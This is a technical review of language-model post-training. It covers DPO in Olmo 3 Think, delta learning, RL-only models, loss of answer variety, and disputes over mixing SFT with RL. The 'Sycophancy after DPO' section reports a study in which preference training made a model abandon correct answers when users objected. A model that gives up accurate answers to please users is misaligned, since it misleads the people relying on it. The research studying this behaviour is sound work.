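DeepSeek trained R1 without DPO. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) instead made DPO the middle of three training stages for Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model from late 2025, and released the checkpoint from each stage. After the same number of RL steps, a 7-billion-parameter version trained with DPO scored about 2 points higher than one trained without it. But the DPO version was already ahead before RL began, which suggests that DPO improved the model directly rather than making RL more effective. Similar preference pairs also made a related Olmo 3 model much more likely to give up correct answers when a user objected.

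### From Llama 3 to Olmo 3

Meta's Llama 3 (July 2024) alternated SFT with DPO over six rounds, according to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 podcast episode hosted by Lambert. In each round, Meta fitted a reward model, sampled several answers to each prompt, ran SFT on the answers the reward model scored highest, and then ran DPO. The best models from each round seeded the next. Meta used the reward model only to filter answers, and no stage used RL.

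Four months later, Ai2's *Tulu 3* replaced the rounds with a single pass of SFT, DPO and RLVR. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 made the preference data. Strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, answered 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers at a cost of about $10,000. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen one, and a lower-scoring answer became the rejected one.

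Olmo 3 kept this order and added long reasoning. Lambert, who worked on both projects, says Ai2 ported reasoning into its existing recipe instead of rebuilding R1's, partly because it was too small to run a more complicated one. Ai2's choice is therefore not in itself evidence that three stages work better than R1's four.

### The three stages of Olmo 3 Think

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes versions of Think with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples of worked reasoning, mostly written by R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

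In the DPO stage, the 32-billion-parameter model trained on 200,000 preference pairs and the smaller one on 150,000. Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one, both with reasoning turned on. No judge compared the two answers. The team filtered the chosen answers by topic and removed those that mentioned another model's identity, but did not filter the rejected answers, because mistakes in them might make the contrast more useful.

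The team used a version of the DPO loss carried over from Tulu 3, which divides each answer's log-ratio by its length in tokens:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right).$$

With $\beta$ set to 5, the policy predicts which answer is preferred with 90% confidence when the two answers' average log-ratios per token differ by 0.44. The smaller model was trained on each pair once, in fewer than 1,200 updates, at a learning rate of $8\times10^{-8}$, about a twelfth of Hugging Face's default for DPO.

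The last stage used a variant of GRPO on about 105,000 prompts. Programs checked mathematics, code and instruction following, while a language model graded general chat. The team removed the KL penalty and replaced any group whose answers all received the same reward. The smaller model trained for 1,400 steps and the larger one for 750. Ai2 later continued the larger model's run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

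The table shows the larger model's scores after each stage.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics: AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Logic puzzles: ZebraLogic | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Programming: LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Following instructions: IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| Following unfamiliar instructions: IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
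| Preference, judged by a model: AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Not every skill improved at every stage, although Ettinger and colleagues write of consistent gains across all three. DPO raised the programming score by 6 points but lowered both instruction-following scores by about 3. RL more than made up that loss. It also gradually reversed DPO's largest gain, on AlpacaEval, where the score was back at its SFT level after 2,300 steps.

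### Learning from the gap between two answers

Using such a weak model for the rejected answers follows Geng and colleagues' idea of delta learning. They propose that the difference in quality between two answers can improve a model even when neither answer is better than the model's own, so that SFT on the better one would do nothing or cause harm.

The simplest experiment measured how many bold section headings a model wrote. Llama 3.2 3B originally averaged 5.9 per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it averaged 4.4. But after DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, it averaged 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs cut the average to 1.1, and using pairs with three headings in both answers left it close to the original, at 6.1. Preferring three headings over two had trained the model to write more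 headings without setting a limit on the number.

The algebra behind DPO accounts for this. Suppose model $C$ writes every chosen answer and model $R$ every rejected one. As Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, point out, the reward that best explains such labels is the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, $\log(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$. Putting that reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

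$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose a habit appears in 30% of the student's answers, 20% of $C$'s and 10% of $R$'s. SFT on $C$'s answers would lower the student's rate toward 20%. With $\beta$ at 1, the formula multiplies the student's 30% by 2 and its other 70% by 0.8/0.9. Rescaling the two results to add up to 100% puts the habit in about 49% of answers. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimum is above 99.9%, so a developer may need to stop training well before the model reaches it.

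Geng and colleagues also studied a simpler case mathematically, in which the student and both teachers are linear classifiers. Training pushes the student toward the better teacher and away from the worse one. Since the better teacher is closer to the truth, the direction from the worse teacher to the better one is partly toward the truth, even if both teachers are poor. Teachers that are right 67% and 60% of the time can therefore improve a student that is right 80% of the time. The proof requires the teachers' mistakes not to be too similar to the student's, which is likely when the classifiers have many dimensions. It also requires training to stop before the student picks up the teachers' errors.

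In a realistic test, the team replaced the answers in Tulu 3's preference data with answers from two small models, using those from Qwen 2.5 3B as chosen and those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected. It kept the same prompts and 8-billion-parameter starting model. Training on the new pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while the original data raised it to 63.0. Generating the new answers took about 6% of the computation and required no judge.

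Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen answers, scored 63.1 on MATH, about twice the student's 31.2, so some of the student's improvement there could be ordinary learning from a better model. The improvement in instruction following is harder to explain this way. DPO raised the student from 71.3 to 78.6 on IFEval, although Qwen scored only 64.0.

*Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026), a set of slides on bringing this research into Olmo 3, gives another clean example. The same student model started at 76.0% on GSM8K. SFT on answers from Llama 3.2 3B, which scores 75.7%, lowered the student's score to 70.3%. DPO with those answers as chosen and a 1-billion-parameter Llama's answers as rejected raised it to 81.5%.

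A positive gap doesn't always help. Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point quality scale, then leveled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one left the student worse than before training. In those runs, the student gave lower probability to both answers, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is particularly harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because training then suppresses good behavior.

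### DPO compared with more SFT on the same answers

Ettinger and colleagues tested the idea on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter Think model. They gave one copy more SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers and trained another with DPO, using those answers as the chosen responses in the preference pairs.

| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
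| SFT checkpoint | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

The extra SFT lowered all ten scores. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the chosen answers were worse than the examples the model had learned from. That is possible, since much of the original SFT data had passed correctness checks that the chosen answers had not. But the teacher, Qwen3 32B, averages 83.2 on these benchmarks, 13 points above the student, so a weak teacher doesn't explain the drop. Limozin and colleagues' reruns of other teams' baselines suggest that an unsuitable learning rate can also make SFT on good answers harmful. The experiment is therefore better evidence that DPO helped than that the model had nothing left to gain from imitation.

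Ai2 found further evidence that the gap matters while training Olmo 3 Instruct, a version that answers without long reasoning. Its SFT checkpoint averaged 51.9, and DPO on an older preference dataset raised that to 55.5. Updating the dataset with answers from stronger models and a stronger judge gave no improvement, at 55.4, probably because both answers in each pair were now good. Adding weak models to the pool and always rejecting the worst answer raised the average to 57.4. Using only pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B gave 57.6, and combining them with the judged pairs gave 60.4.

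Scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while AIME 2024 scores were still rising at that point. The amount of DPO therefore involves a trade-off between skills, and Ai2 tuned the size of the dataset.

### RL from the DPO and SFT checkpoints

Ettinger and colleagues tested whether DPO was worth including before RL by running 1,000 steps of RL on the 7-billion-parameter model from both the SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint. The first column is the average of ten benchmarks, five of which appear separately.

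| Stages | Average | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 69.6 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RL | 71.9 | 70.0 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 73.2 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

The full sequence of SFT, DPO and RL has the best average score. But RL added 1.8 points to the SFT checkpoint's average and only 1.4 to the DPO checkpoint's, which doesn't support Ettinger and colleagues' claim that RL yields greater improvements after DPO than directly after SFT. The DPO model's lead shrank slightly, from 2.6 points to 2.2, and RL lowered its scores on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. The simplest reading is that DPO and RL each improve the model and most of their gains don't overlap.

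Each result comes from a single run. The DPO model's average lead of 2.2 points over ten benchmarks is probably not due to evaluation noise, since repeated tests of one model differ by well under a point on most of them. GPQA is the noisiest benchmark, and the DPO model leads by 7.5 points there, but its average lead without GPQA is still 1.6 points. The larger uncertainty is how much two RL runs from the same checkpoint would differ.

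The two runs also used different prompts. Before RL, Ai2 had each starting model answer every prompt eight times and removed the prompts that model solved more than five times. The SFT model's prompts therefore included some that the DPO model had solved too often to keep. Ai2 also trained the SFT model on the DPO model's prompts, and it performed about the same, so the difference in prompts is unlikely to explain the gap.

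Extra training is harder to rule out, because the DPO model had learned from 150,000 pairs that the SFT model was not trained on. DPO itself takes little computation, but someone first has to generate the answers. If answer lengths are similar, generating 150,000 answers with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about as much computation as generating 690,000 with a 7-billion-parameter one, which is more than the 512,000 sampled during the 1,000 steps of RL. For a developer starting without the pairs, a fairer comparison would give the SFT model perhaps twice as many RL steps. A developer who uses Ai2's published pairs avoids most of the computation needed to produce them.

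More RL might narrow the gap, depending on the skill. On OMEGA, a set of mathematics problems that the RL data targeted, the two models ended with about the same score. On AIME 2025, the SFT model nearly caught up. The DPO model kept its lead on AlpacaEval, where RL didn't improve scores.

On AIME, the DPO checkpoint had a higher pass@k than the SFT checkpoint for every $k$ up to 32, which is one sign that DPO prepared the model for RL in a way the averages don't show. The DPO model was therefore solving some problems that the SFT model rarely or never solved, and those can give RL correct answers to reinforce. The 1,000-step RL runs don't show a larger gain from this, but longer runs might.

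A checkpoint's score can be a poor predictor of how well the model will do after further training. Geng and Lambert describe an SFT checkpoint that scored lower than another but ended far ahead of it after DPO. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ai2 filtered the chat pairs so that the chosen and rejected answers differed by at most 100 tokens. With this filter, the model wrote shorter answers and scored lower after DPO but higher after RL. Ettinger and colleagues think the shorter answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed during RL. These cases fit Aphale and Liu's finding that the best SFT checkpoint can be a bad starting point for RL. They also mean that a team can't safely tune each stage separately.

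All these models went through the stages once, in the same order. The comparison therefore tests whether adding DPO to SFT and RL helps, but not whether it helps to follow RL with more SFT, as in R1, or with DPO.

### The RL-only models

Ai2 also released Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a group of 7-billion-parameter models trained with RL directly from the base model. Ai2 trained the mathematics version on about 13,300 problems for 2,000 steps. Its improved 3.1 release leveled off at about 50% on AIME. The finished Think model of the same size scored 71.6% on AIME 2024 and 64.6% on AIME 2025.

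This gap is weak evidence about the order of stages. Think already scored 69.6% and 57.6% after SFT alone, because it had been trained on more than two million answers from larger reasoning models. Ai2 also tested RL-Zero at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and Think at 0.6, so comparing their percentages directly is unreliable. The models differed less in the amount of RL, with about 512,000 sampled answers for RL-Zero and 717,000 for Think.

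RL-Zero's base model had also trained on reasoning before RL, because Ai2 deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the last part of pre-training. When Ai2 ran RL on an early base model trained on too little of this material, the answers didn't grow longer and the model didn't learn to check its work or backtrack. Leaked test questions probably don't explain RL-Zero's gains, though. Earlier research had found that RL with random rewards can raise scores if a model has memorized the test, but Olmo 3 didn't improve under random rewards.

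Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared the models on the easier GSM8K. With one answer per problem, the RL-Zero models scored between 49% and 61%, the base model 56% and Think 93%. With 16 attempts, every model solved 94% to 97% of the problems. On this test, Think's advantage was that it solved problems more reliably, since the base model could already solve nearly all of them within 16 attempts. The wording of the questions may have held RL-Zero back, because Ai2 had found that models trained from the base did much better with plain prompts.

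### Sycophancy after DPO

A model that learns from the differences between two other models can also learn unintended ones. Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model answers a question correctly and then changes its answer because the user objects. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had answered correctly, and followed each with 11 objections, such as telling the model to acknowledge its mistake.

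The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after RL. Blank and colleagues tested Instruct, not Think, but Think's preference pairs came from the same two Qwen3 models.

The training data contained almost nothing resembling the behavior. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11. None of those 11 showed a model abandoning a correct answer. But the teachers differed in how often they give in to objections, with Qwen3 32B doing so 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training only on pairs from these two models produced a 35% rate of the behavior. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers produced a rate of 0.6%, far below the SFT checkpoint's.

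The team then trained 15 more models on pairs from other teachers. As the delta learning formula predicts, the log of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the student's rate. SFT on the chosen answers alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, while six other preference losses raised it at least as much as DPO.

DPO doesn't always increase sycophancy. In the original Tulu 3, whose pairs came from many models and a GPT-4o judge, sycophancy fell slightly after DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, sycophancy more than doubled. Using many models makes it less likely that one habit separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. Filtering individual pairs is less promising. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious ones had little effect, because the signal was spread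 thinly over the whole dataset.

### Where answers become less varied

Karouzos and colleagues tracked another side effect, the loss of variety in a model's answers, through the same stages. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average variety remaining after each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
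|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety in SFT, where two models had written nearly all the examples. Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint and recovered some of that variety, probably because its examples came from more sources. Instruct then lost 23 points in DPO, compared with 4 for Think. The effect of DPO on variety therefore depended heavily on the data and on how much variety the model still had.

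Some of this loss is desirable, because a model that stops making mistakes also gives fewer different answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained in a test of short Python programs and 83% in a test of following instructions. The measure also excludes the reasoning before the final answer, so the loss doesn't conflict with the rise in pass@k that Ai2 saw after DPO.

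The loss of variety is clearest in creative writing. Think's and Instruct's stories were each about 63% less varied than the base model's, although a judge model preferred them more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time.

### Why most leading recipes dropped DPO

Among the recipes that Interconnects reviews, Olmo 3's is the most recent with a DPO stage. The Interconnects outlines of six models from 2026 (MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MAI-Thinking-1) don't mention DPO, but they are brief, and some of the models' developers first train specialist models with older recipes that could include it. SmolLM3, from 2025, used DPO after SFT but had no RL stage.

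Finbarr Timbers, who also worked on Olmo 3, says in the episode that DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes with R1. Most developers now include preferences in the reward for RL, as DeepSeek did in R1's final stage.

Lambert hypothesizes that these developers no longer need DPO. In SFT, Olmo 3 learned from answers by Qwen and DeepSeek models, which were quite unlike what its own base model would write. He thinks this leaves minor flaws that DPO can correct. A laboratory that makes its SFT data with its own models has fewer of these flaws. He still expects DPO to be an efficient choice for a team building its first training recipe.

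Timbers is less sure that the change had a good technical reason, and suspects that some of it followed fashion more than rigorous ablations (experiments that remove one part of a recipe to measure its effect). Timbers cites Nemotron 3 Super as an example. Nvidia trained it with a traditional stage of RL on human preferences, which had also gone out of fashion, and reported large gains from that stage.

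Ai2's results are compatible with both views. The SFT model caught up, or nearly did, on some of the skills that RL targeted, so a laboratory that can run RL for much longer may gain less from DPO. But Ai2 ran that comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from other developers' models, which is where Lambert expects DPO to help. Testing the hypothesis would require adding DPO to a pipeline like R1's, where the SFT data comes from the developer's own models, and checking whether the gain disappears.

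## The dispute over mixing SFT and RL in one stage

The developers of R1 and Olmo 3 kept SFT and RL in separate stages. In 2025, several research groups reported that combining the two in one stage works better. In April 2026, Limozin and colleagues found that software bugs and a poor learning rate had weakened the SFT baselines in many of these comparisons. With the baselines corrected, SFT followed by RL scored higher in mathematics than all five mixed methods they considered. Mixing may still help outside mathematics or when worked solutions are scarce. An October 2026 study also suggests that mixing helps a model keep skills it already has.

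### The case for mixing

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every answer it samples is wrong. This can be a serious problem for a weak model. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) applied RL to Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose base model, on an easy and a hard set of mathematics problems. The training reward rose on the easy set but collapsed to zero on the hard one.

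In *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured which problems each method helps with. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, one with SFT and one with RL, for 120 steps each. They then sorted 1,000 other questions by how often the original model had solved them in eight attempts. RL did better on questions the model had solved at least three times, and SFT did better on those it had never solved. But SFT also made the model fail some questions it could solve before.

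Ma and colleagues conclude that SFT should focus on the problems that a model can't learn to solve through RL. A developer who runs SFT first has to choose the SFT examples before knowing which problems those are.

Another argument is that RL may undo part of an earlier SFT stage. In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran 350 steps of SFT followed by 150 of RL, and performance dipped when RL began. They suggest the model was forgetting some of what SFT had taught it. They also found that SFT moved the model's probabilities far from the base model's and RL then moved them partway back. But scores rose as RL moved them back, so RL may have been removing imitated habits that didn't help. In Limozin and colleagues' runs, for example, RL after SFT shortened the average answer from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700 while accuracy improved.

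Fu and colleagues also tested SFT after RL, an order used in some multi-stage pipelines. On five mathematics benchmarks, SFT alone averaged 47.3, RL alone 49.4, and SFT followed by RL 52.5. Applying SFT after RL lowered the average to 37.4. DeepSeek avoided this risk in R1 by restarting from the base model for its second SFT stage. Its reasoning examples also came from its own RL-trained model, while Fu and colleagues used examples from a different model.

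### How LUFFY, ReLIFT and SRFT work

Yu and colleagues survey two kinds of mixed training. SRFT sums weighted SFT and RL losses, and ReLIFT uses SFT only on problems the policy fails to solve. LUFFY has no SFT loss and instead uses expert solutions in its RL training.

In Yan and colleagues' LUFFY, each GRPO group contains seven answers from the policy and one solution written by DeepSeek-R1. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, without division by the standard deviation. R1's solution matters most when the policy can't solve the problem. If the policy's seven answers are all wrong, the mean is 1/8, so R1's solution gets an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong answer gets −0.125. If six of the seven are right, R1's solution gets only 0.125, the same as each of the policy's correct answers.

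GRPO also multiplies each token's advantage by a ratio: the current policy's probability for the token, divided by the probability given by whichever model wrote it. For R1's tokens, Yan and colleagues set the second probability to 1, partly because the two models divide text into tokens differently. The ratio is then just the policy's own probability, $\pi$, and the size of the push toward R1's token is proportional to

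$$\pi(1-\pi).$$

This is 0.25 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.01. The policy would mostly learn the parts of R1's solution that it was already likely to write.

To correct this, LUFFY replaces $\pi$ with $\pi/(\pi+0.1)$, which changes the push to

$$\frac{0.1\,\pi(1-\pi)}{(\pi+0.1)^2}.$$

The likely token now gets about 0.07 and the unlikely one about 0.08. Without this correction, the mixed run improved faster than RL at first but ended at about the same level.

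ReLIFT, from Ma and colleagues, runs ordinary RL with eight answers per problem. Whenever all eight are wrong, it adds a correct solution from R1 to a buffer. Once the buffer contains a full batch, ReLIFT does one SFT step on it and returns to RL. SFT steps become rarer as the policy improves. The run used 8,640 expert solutions, compared with about 46,000 for the full SFT baseline.

The results depended on when SFT ran and which problems it used. When Ma and colleagues added an SFT step after every RL step, training collapsed. Running SFT at fixed intervals, or on problems the policy could already sometimes solve, gave lower accuracy and longer answers.

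At every step, SRFT sums losses from SFT on the expert solutions, RL on the same solutions in the style of LUFFY, and RL on the policy's own answers. Two of the weights depend on the policy's entropy, $H$, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. The SFT loss is weighted by $0.5e^{-H}$, and the loss on the policy's own correct answers by $0.1e^{H}$. These weights are about 0.41 and 0.12 at an entropy of 0.2, and about 0.18 and 0.27 at an entropy of 1, so higher entropy shifts weight from imitation to the policy's own correct answers. When Fu and colleagues fixed either weight at 1, the average score fell by 3 to 4 points.

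All three teams trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions from R1. The table shows the average scores they reported. The benchmarks differ between rows, and ReLIFT's include one general-knowledge test, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Mixed method | RL-only | SFT | SFT-then-RL | Mixed method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | 45.5 | 44.1 | 48.2 | 50.1 |
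| ReLIFT | 46.9 | 49.0 | 50.8 | 52.6 |
| SRFT | 49.3 | 54.3 | 54.5 | 59.5 |

The abstract of *SRFT* gives 59.1 instead of 59.5, because the paper contains two different scores for one benchmark.

The mixed methods also appeared to need less training time. LUFFY took 77 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 130 for SFT-then-RL, and ReLIFT took 52 hours, compared with 57 or more. LUFFY's largest lead was outside mathematics, where it averaged 57.8 on three tests and SFT-then-RL averaged 44.8. Yan and colleagues attributed the gap to rigid imitation learned during the SFT stage.

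The table shows that RL after SFT added only 0.2 points in Fu and colleagues' runs, which looks odd in hindsight because RL alone had improved the base model by more than 25 points.

### Adding the two losses together

The simplest way to mix SFT and RL is to minimize the sum of their losses. Fu and colleagues found in a preliminary test that this did better than RL alone. Yan and colleagues found the opposite, with scores of 40.1 for the combined loss and 45.5 for RL alone. Ma and colleagues report 48.6 for the combined loss and 46.9 for RL alone, but their average answer lengths for the combined loss are identical to those for plain SFT on all six benchmarks, so the combined-loss row in their table probably contains a copying error.

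*Beyond Two-Stage Training* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the sum with other methods on three models. It used 8,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with reasoning from R1 for the methods that need it. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-only | 32.2 | 21.8 | 42.9 |
| SFT-then-RL | 32.2 | 18.9 | 45.5 |
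| Sum of SFT and RL losses | 29.4 | 20.0 | 40.1 |
| LUFFY | 32.4 | 21.9 | 44.0 |
| SRFT | 31.1 | 19.0 | 39.8 |
| BRIDGE | 36.0 | 24.7 | 49.9 |

The sum scored 1.8 to 2.8 points below RL-only on every model. LUFFY was only slightly better than RL-only, and SRFT was worse on all three models, so this setup did not reproduce the large gains in the original papers.

Chen and colleagues conclude that some SFT updates work against the reward. The learning rate is another possible cause. Limozin and colleagues used a rate fifty times higher for SFT ($5\times10^{-5}$) than for RL ($10^{-6}$), while a run that adds the two losses normally uses one rate for both. Chen and colleagues report a single rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ for all their models, which may be too low for the models to learn much from SFT.

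Their own method, BRIDGE, tries to keep only the SFT updates that help RL. It adds a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to the model. The main weights learn from a weighted mix of the SFT and RL losses, while a second copy of them learns from RL alone. BRIDGE then adjusts the adapter to fit the expert solutions and to increase the main weights' advantage in reward over the RL-only copy. Without that adjustment, the score on Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 49.9 to 40.3, about the same as for the simple sum.

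BRIDGE had the highest average on all three models, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. On Qwen3-8B-Base, its average was 4.4 points higher than that of SFT-then-RL, and 3.5 of those points came from one contest, AMC 2023. That contest has 40 problems, and the model answered each once, so the difference there is seven problems. On the much larger MATH-500 benchmark, SFT-then-RL scored 1.4 points higher.

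### Two bugs and a learning rate

Yan and colleagues trained their SFT baseline with OpenRLHF, an open-source program that uses the DeepSpeed library to spread training over many GPUs. A batch of long solutions often doesn't fit in GPU memory, so the program splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, and adds the gradients together before updating the model. DeepSpeed can save more GPU memory by moving the update to the CPU.

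A change to DeepSpeed in September 2024 introduced a bug in this option. The library copied only the first micro-batch's gradient to the main processor, so in a batch of eight micro-batches, the other seven had no effect on the model. The bug was easy to miss because the program gave no error and the model still learned from the first micro-batch of each batch.

The second bug affected how OpenRLHF averaged the loss. SFT should average over all the answer tokens in a batch, but the program averaged within each smaller batch and then took the average of those averages. Suppose one batch has 100 answer tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another has 900 with an average loss of 1.0. The correct average is

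$$\frac{100\times 2.0 + 900\times 1.0}{1000} = 1.1,$$

while the average of the two averages is 1.5. Each token in the short batch counts nine times as much as each token in the long one. The error comes from pre-training software, where every batch has the same number of tokens and the two calculations agree. In SFT, answers vary in length, so the error affects almost every step.

Limozin and colleagues trained the SFT baseline on Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each combination of fixes. The table shows the average over five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test.

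| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Gradient copying fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl, a separate training program | 53.8 |

The close match between the last two rows makes another large bug in either program unlikely. Corrected SFT without any RL scored higher than the 52.6 that Ma and colleagues reported for ReLIFT on the same six benchmarks.

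In the published comparisons, the gradient bug weakened only the SFT baselines, which ran in software that uses DeepSpeed. The mixed methods ran in verl, which doesn't. Early versions of verl did have the averaging bug, so that bug may have affected both sides. DeepSpeed's developers have since accepted Limozin and colleagues' fix.

The bugs don't explain every weak baseline. Ma and colleagues used Llama-Factory, which also relies on DeepSpeed, but they haven't released their settings. Their SFT score of 49.0 is close to the 48.3 that the bugs produce, so the same fault is likely but unproven.

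Fu and colleagues had a different problem, which was that their SFT learning rate was a tenth of the other teams' and their batches were twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues reran SFT with the other teams' settings, its score rose by 5.5 points, which reduces SRFT's lead over SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1.

### The corrected comparison

With the baselines corrected, Limozin and colleagues ran 500 steps of GRPO after SFT and compared the result with five mixed methods. They reran LUFFY and ReLIFT themselves and took the other methods' scores from the original papers. The five methods include Prefix-RFT, which gives the policy the beginning of an expert solution and has it write the rest, and HPT, which uses SFT when every sampled answer is wrong and GRPO otherwise.

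The table shows average scores on mathematics for two models, and on three tests of science and general knowledge for the first.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then 50 RL steps | 55.6 | 59.2 | – |
| SFT, then 500 RL steps | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
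| ReLIFT, rerun | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| SRFT, published | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT, published | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT, published | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

On the Qwen model, SFT-then-RL beat SRFT, the best mixed method, by 3.8 points in mathematics. That lead is uncertain because scores from different teams aren't strictly comparable. LUFFY scored 46.3 when rerun, but Yan and colleagues had reported 50.1, so a difference in setup changed its score by as much as the lead itself. SRFT would need a rerun too to establish the exact gap. Limozin and colleagues ran their own baselines three times, and the averages varied by only about 0.3 points, but they could run LUFFY and ReLIFT only once each.

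SFT followed by RL has a much clearer lead on Llama, at 22.2 points. Llama had seen far less mathematics in pre-training than Qwen, so it rarely solved the problems at first. After SFT, it earned about 60% of the possible reward at the start of RL, and nearly every group could contain a correct answer. LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps. A full SFT stage therefore worked much better than mixing on Llama, which Yan and colleagues had presented as a model that needs mixing because RL fails on it.

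The earlier papers missed this because their SFT baselines on Llama were poor. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Llama solved 28.6% of MATH-500 after SFT, compared with 68.4% in Limozin and colleagues' runs with the same base model and dataset. Answers from Ma and colleagues' SFT model also averaged close to 2,000 tokens on every mathematics benchmark. That looks like a length limit, which would have cut off many answers, since R1's solutions average about 4,200 tokens.

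### Compute and expert solutions

Limozin and colleagues also estimated the compute for three of the methods. They counted six operations per parameter for each token a model trains on and two per parameter for each token it generates. SFT took $2.43\times10^{19}$ operations and 50 steps of RL took $1.20\times10^{19}$, for a total of $3.63\times10^{19}$. LUFFY took $6.65\times10^{19}$ and ReLIFT took $8.76\times10^{19}$.

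The short run is therefore the fair comparison. It used a little over half of LUFFY's compute and still scored 5.5 points above LUFFY's published result in mathematics. Its learning rate was five times the long run's, which helped it learn quickly. By the same formula, the 500-step run took about $14\times10^{19}$ operations, more than twice as many as LUFFY, so its score of 57.0 isn't evidence that separate stages are more efficient. There are no such estimates for SRFT, Prefix-RFT or HPT.

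The methods also differed in how much they used R1's solutions. SFT trained on all 46,000 three times, for a total of 138,000. LUFFY used about 64,000 in its 500 steps and ReLIFT fewer than 9,000. This makes little difference to a developer who can download the solutions, but it could matter to one who has to pay experts to write them.

When Ma and colleagues trained a model with SFT on only 8,640 solutions and then with RL, it scored 50.8, compared with 52.6 for ReLIFT. The gradient bug may have lowered that baseline score too, and Limozin and colleagues didn't repeat the test with corrected software. ReLIFT may therefore still be better when expert solutions are scarce.

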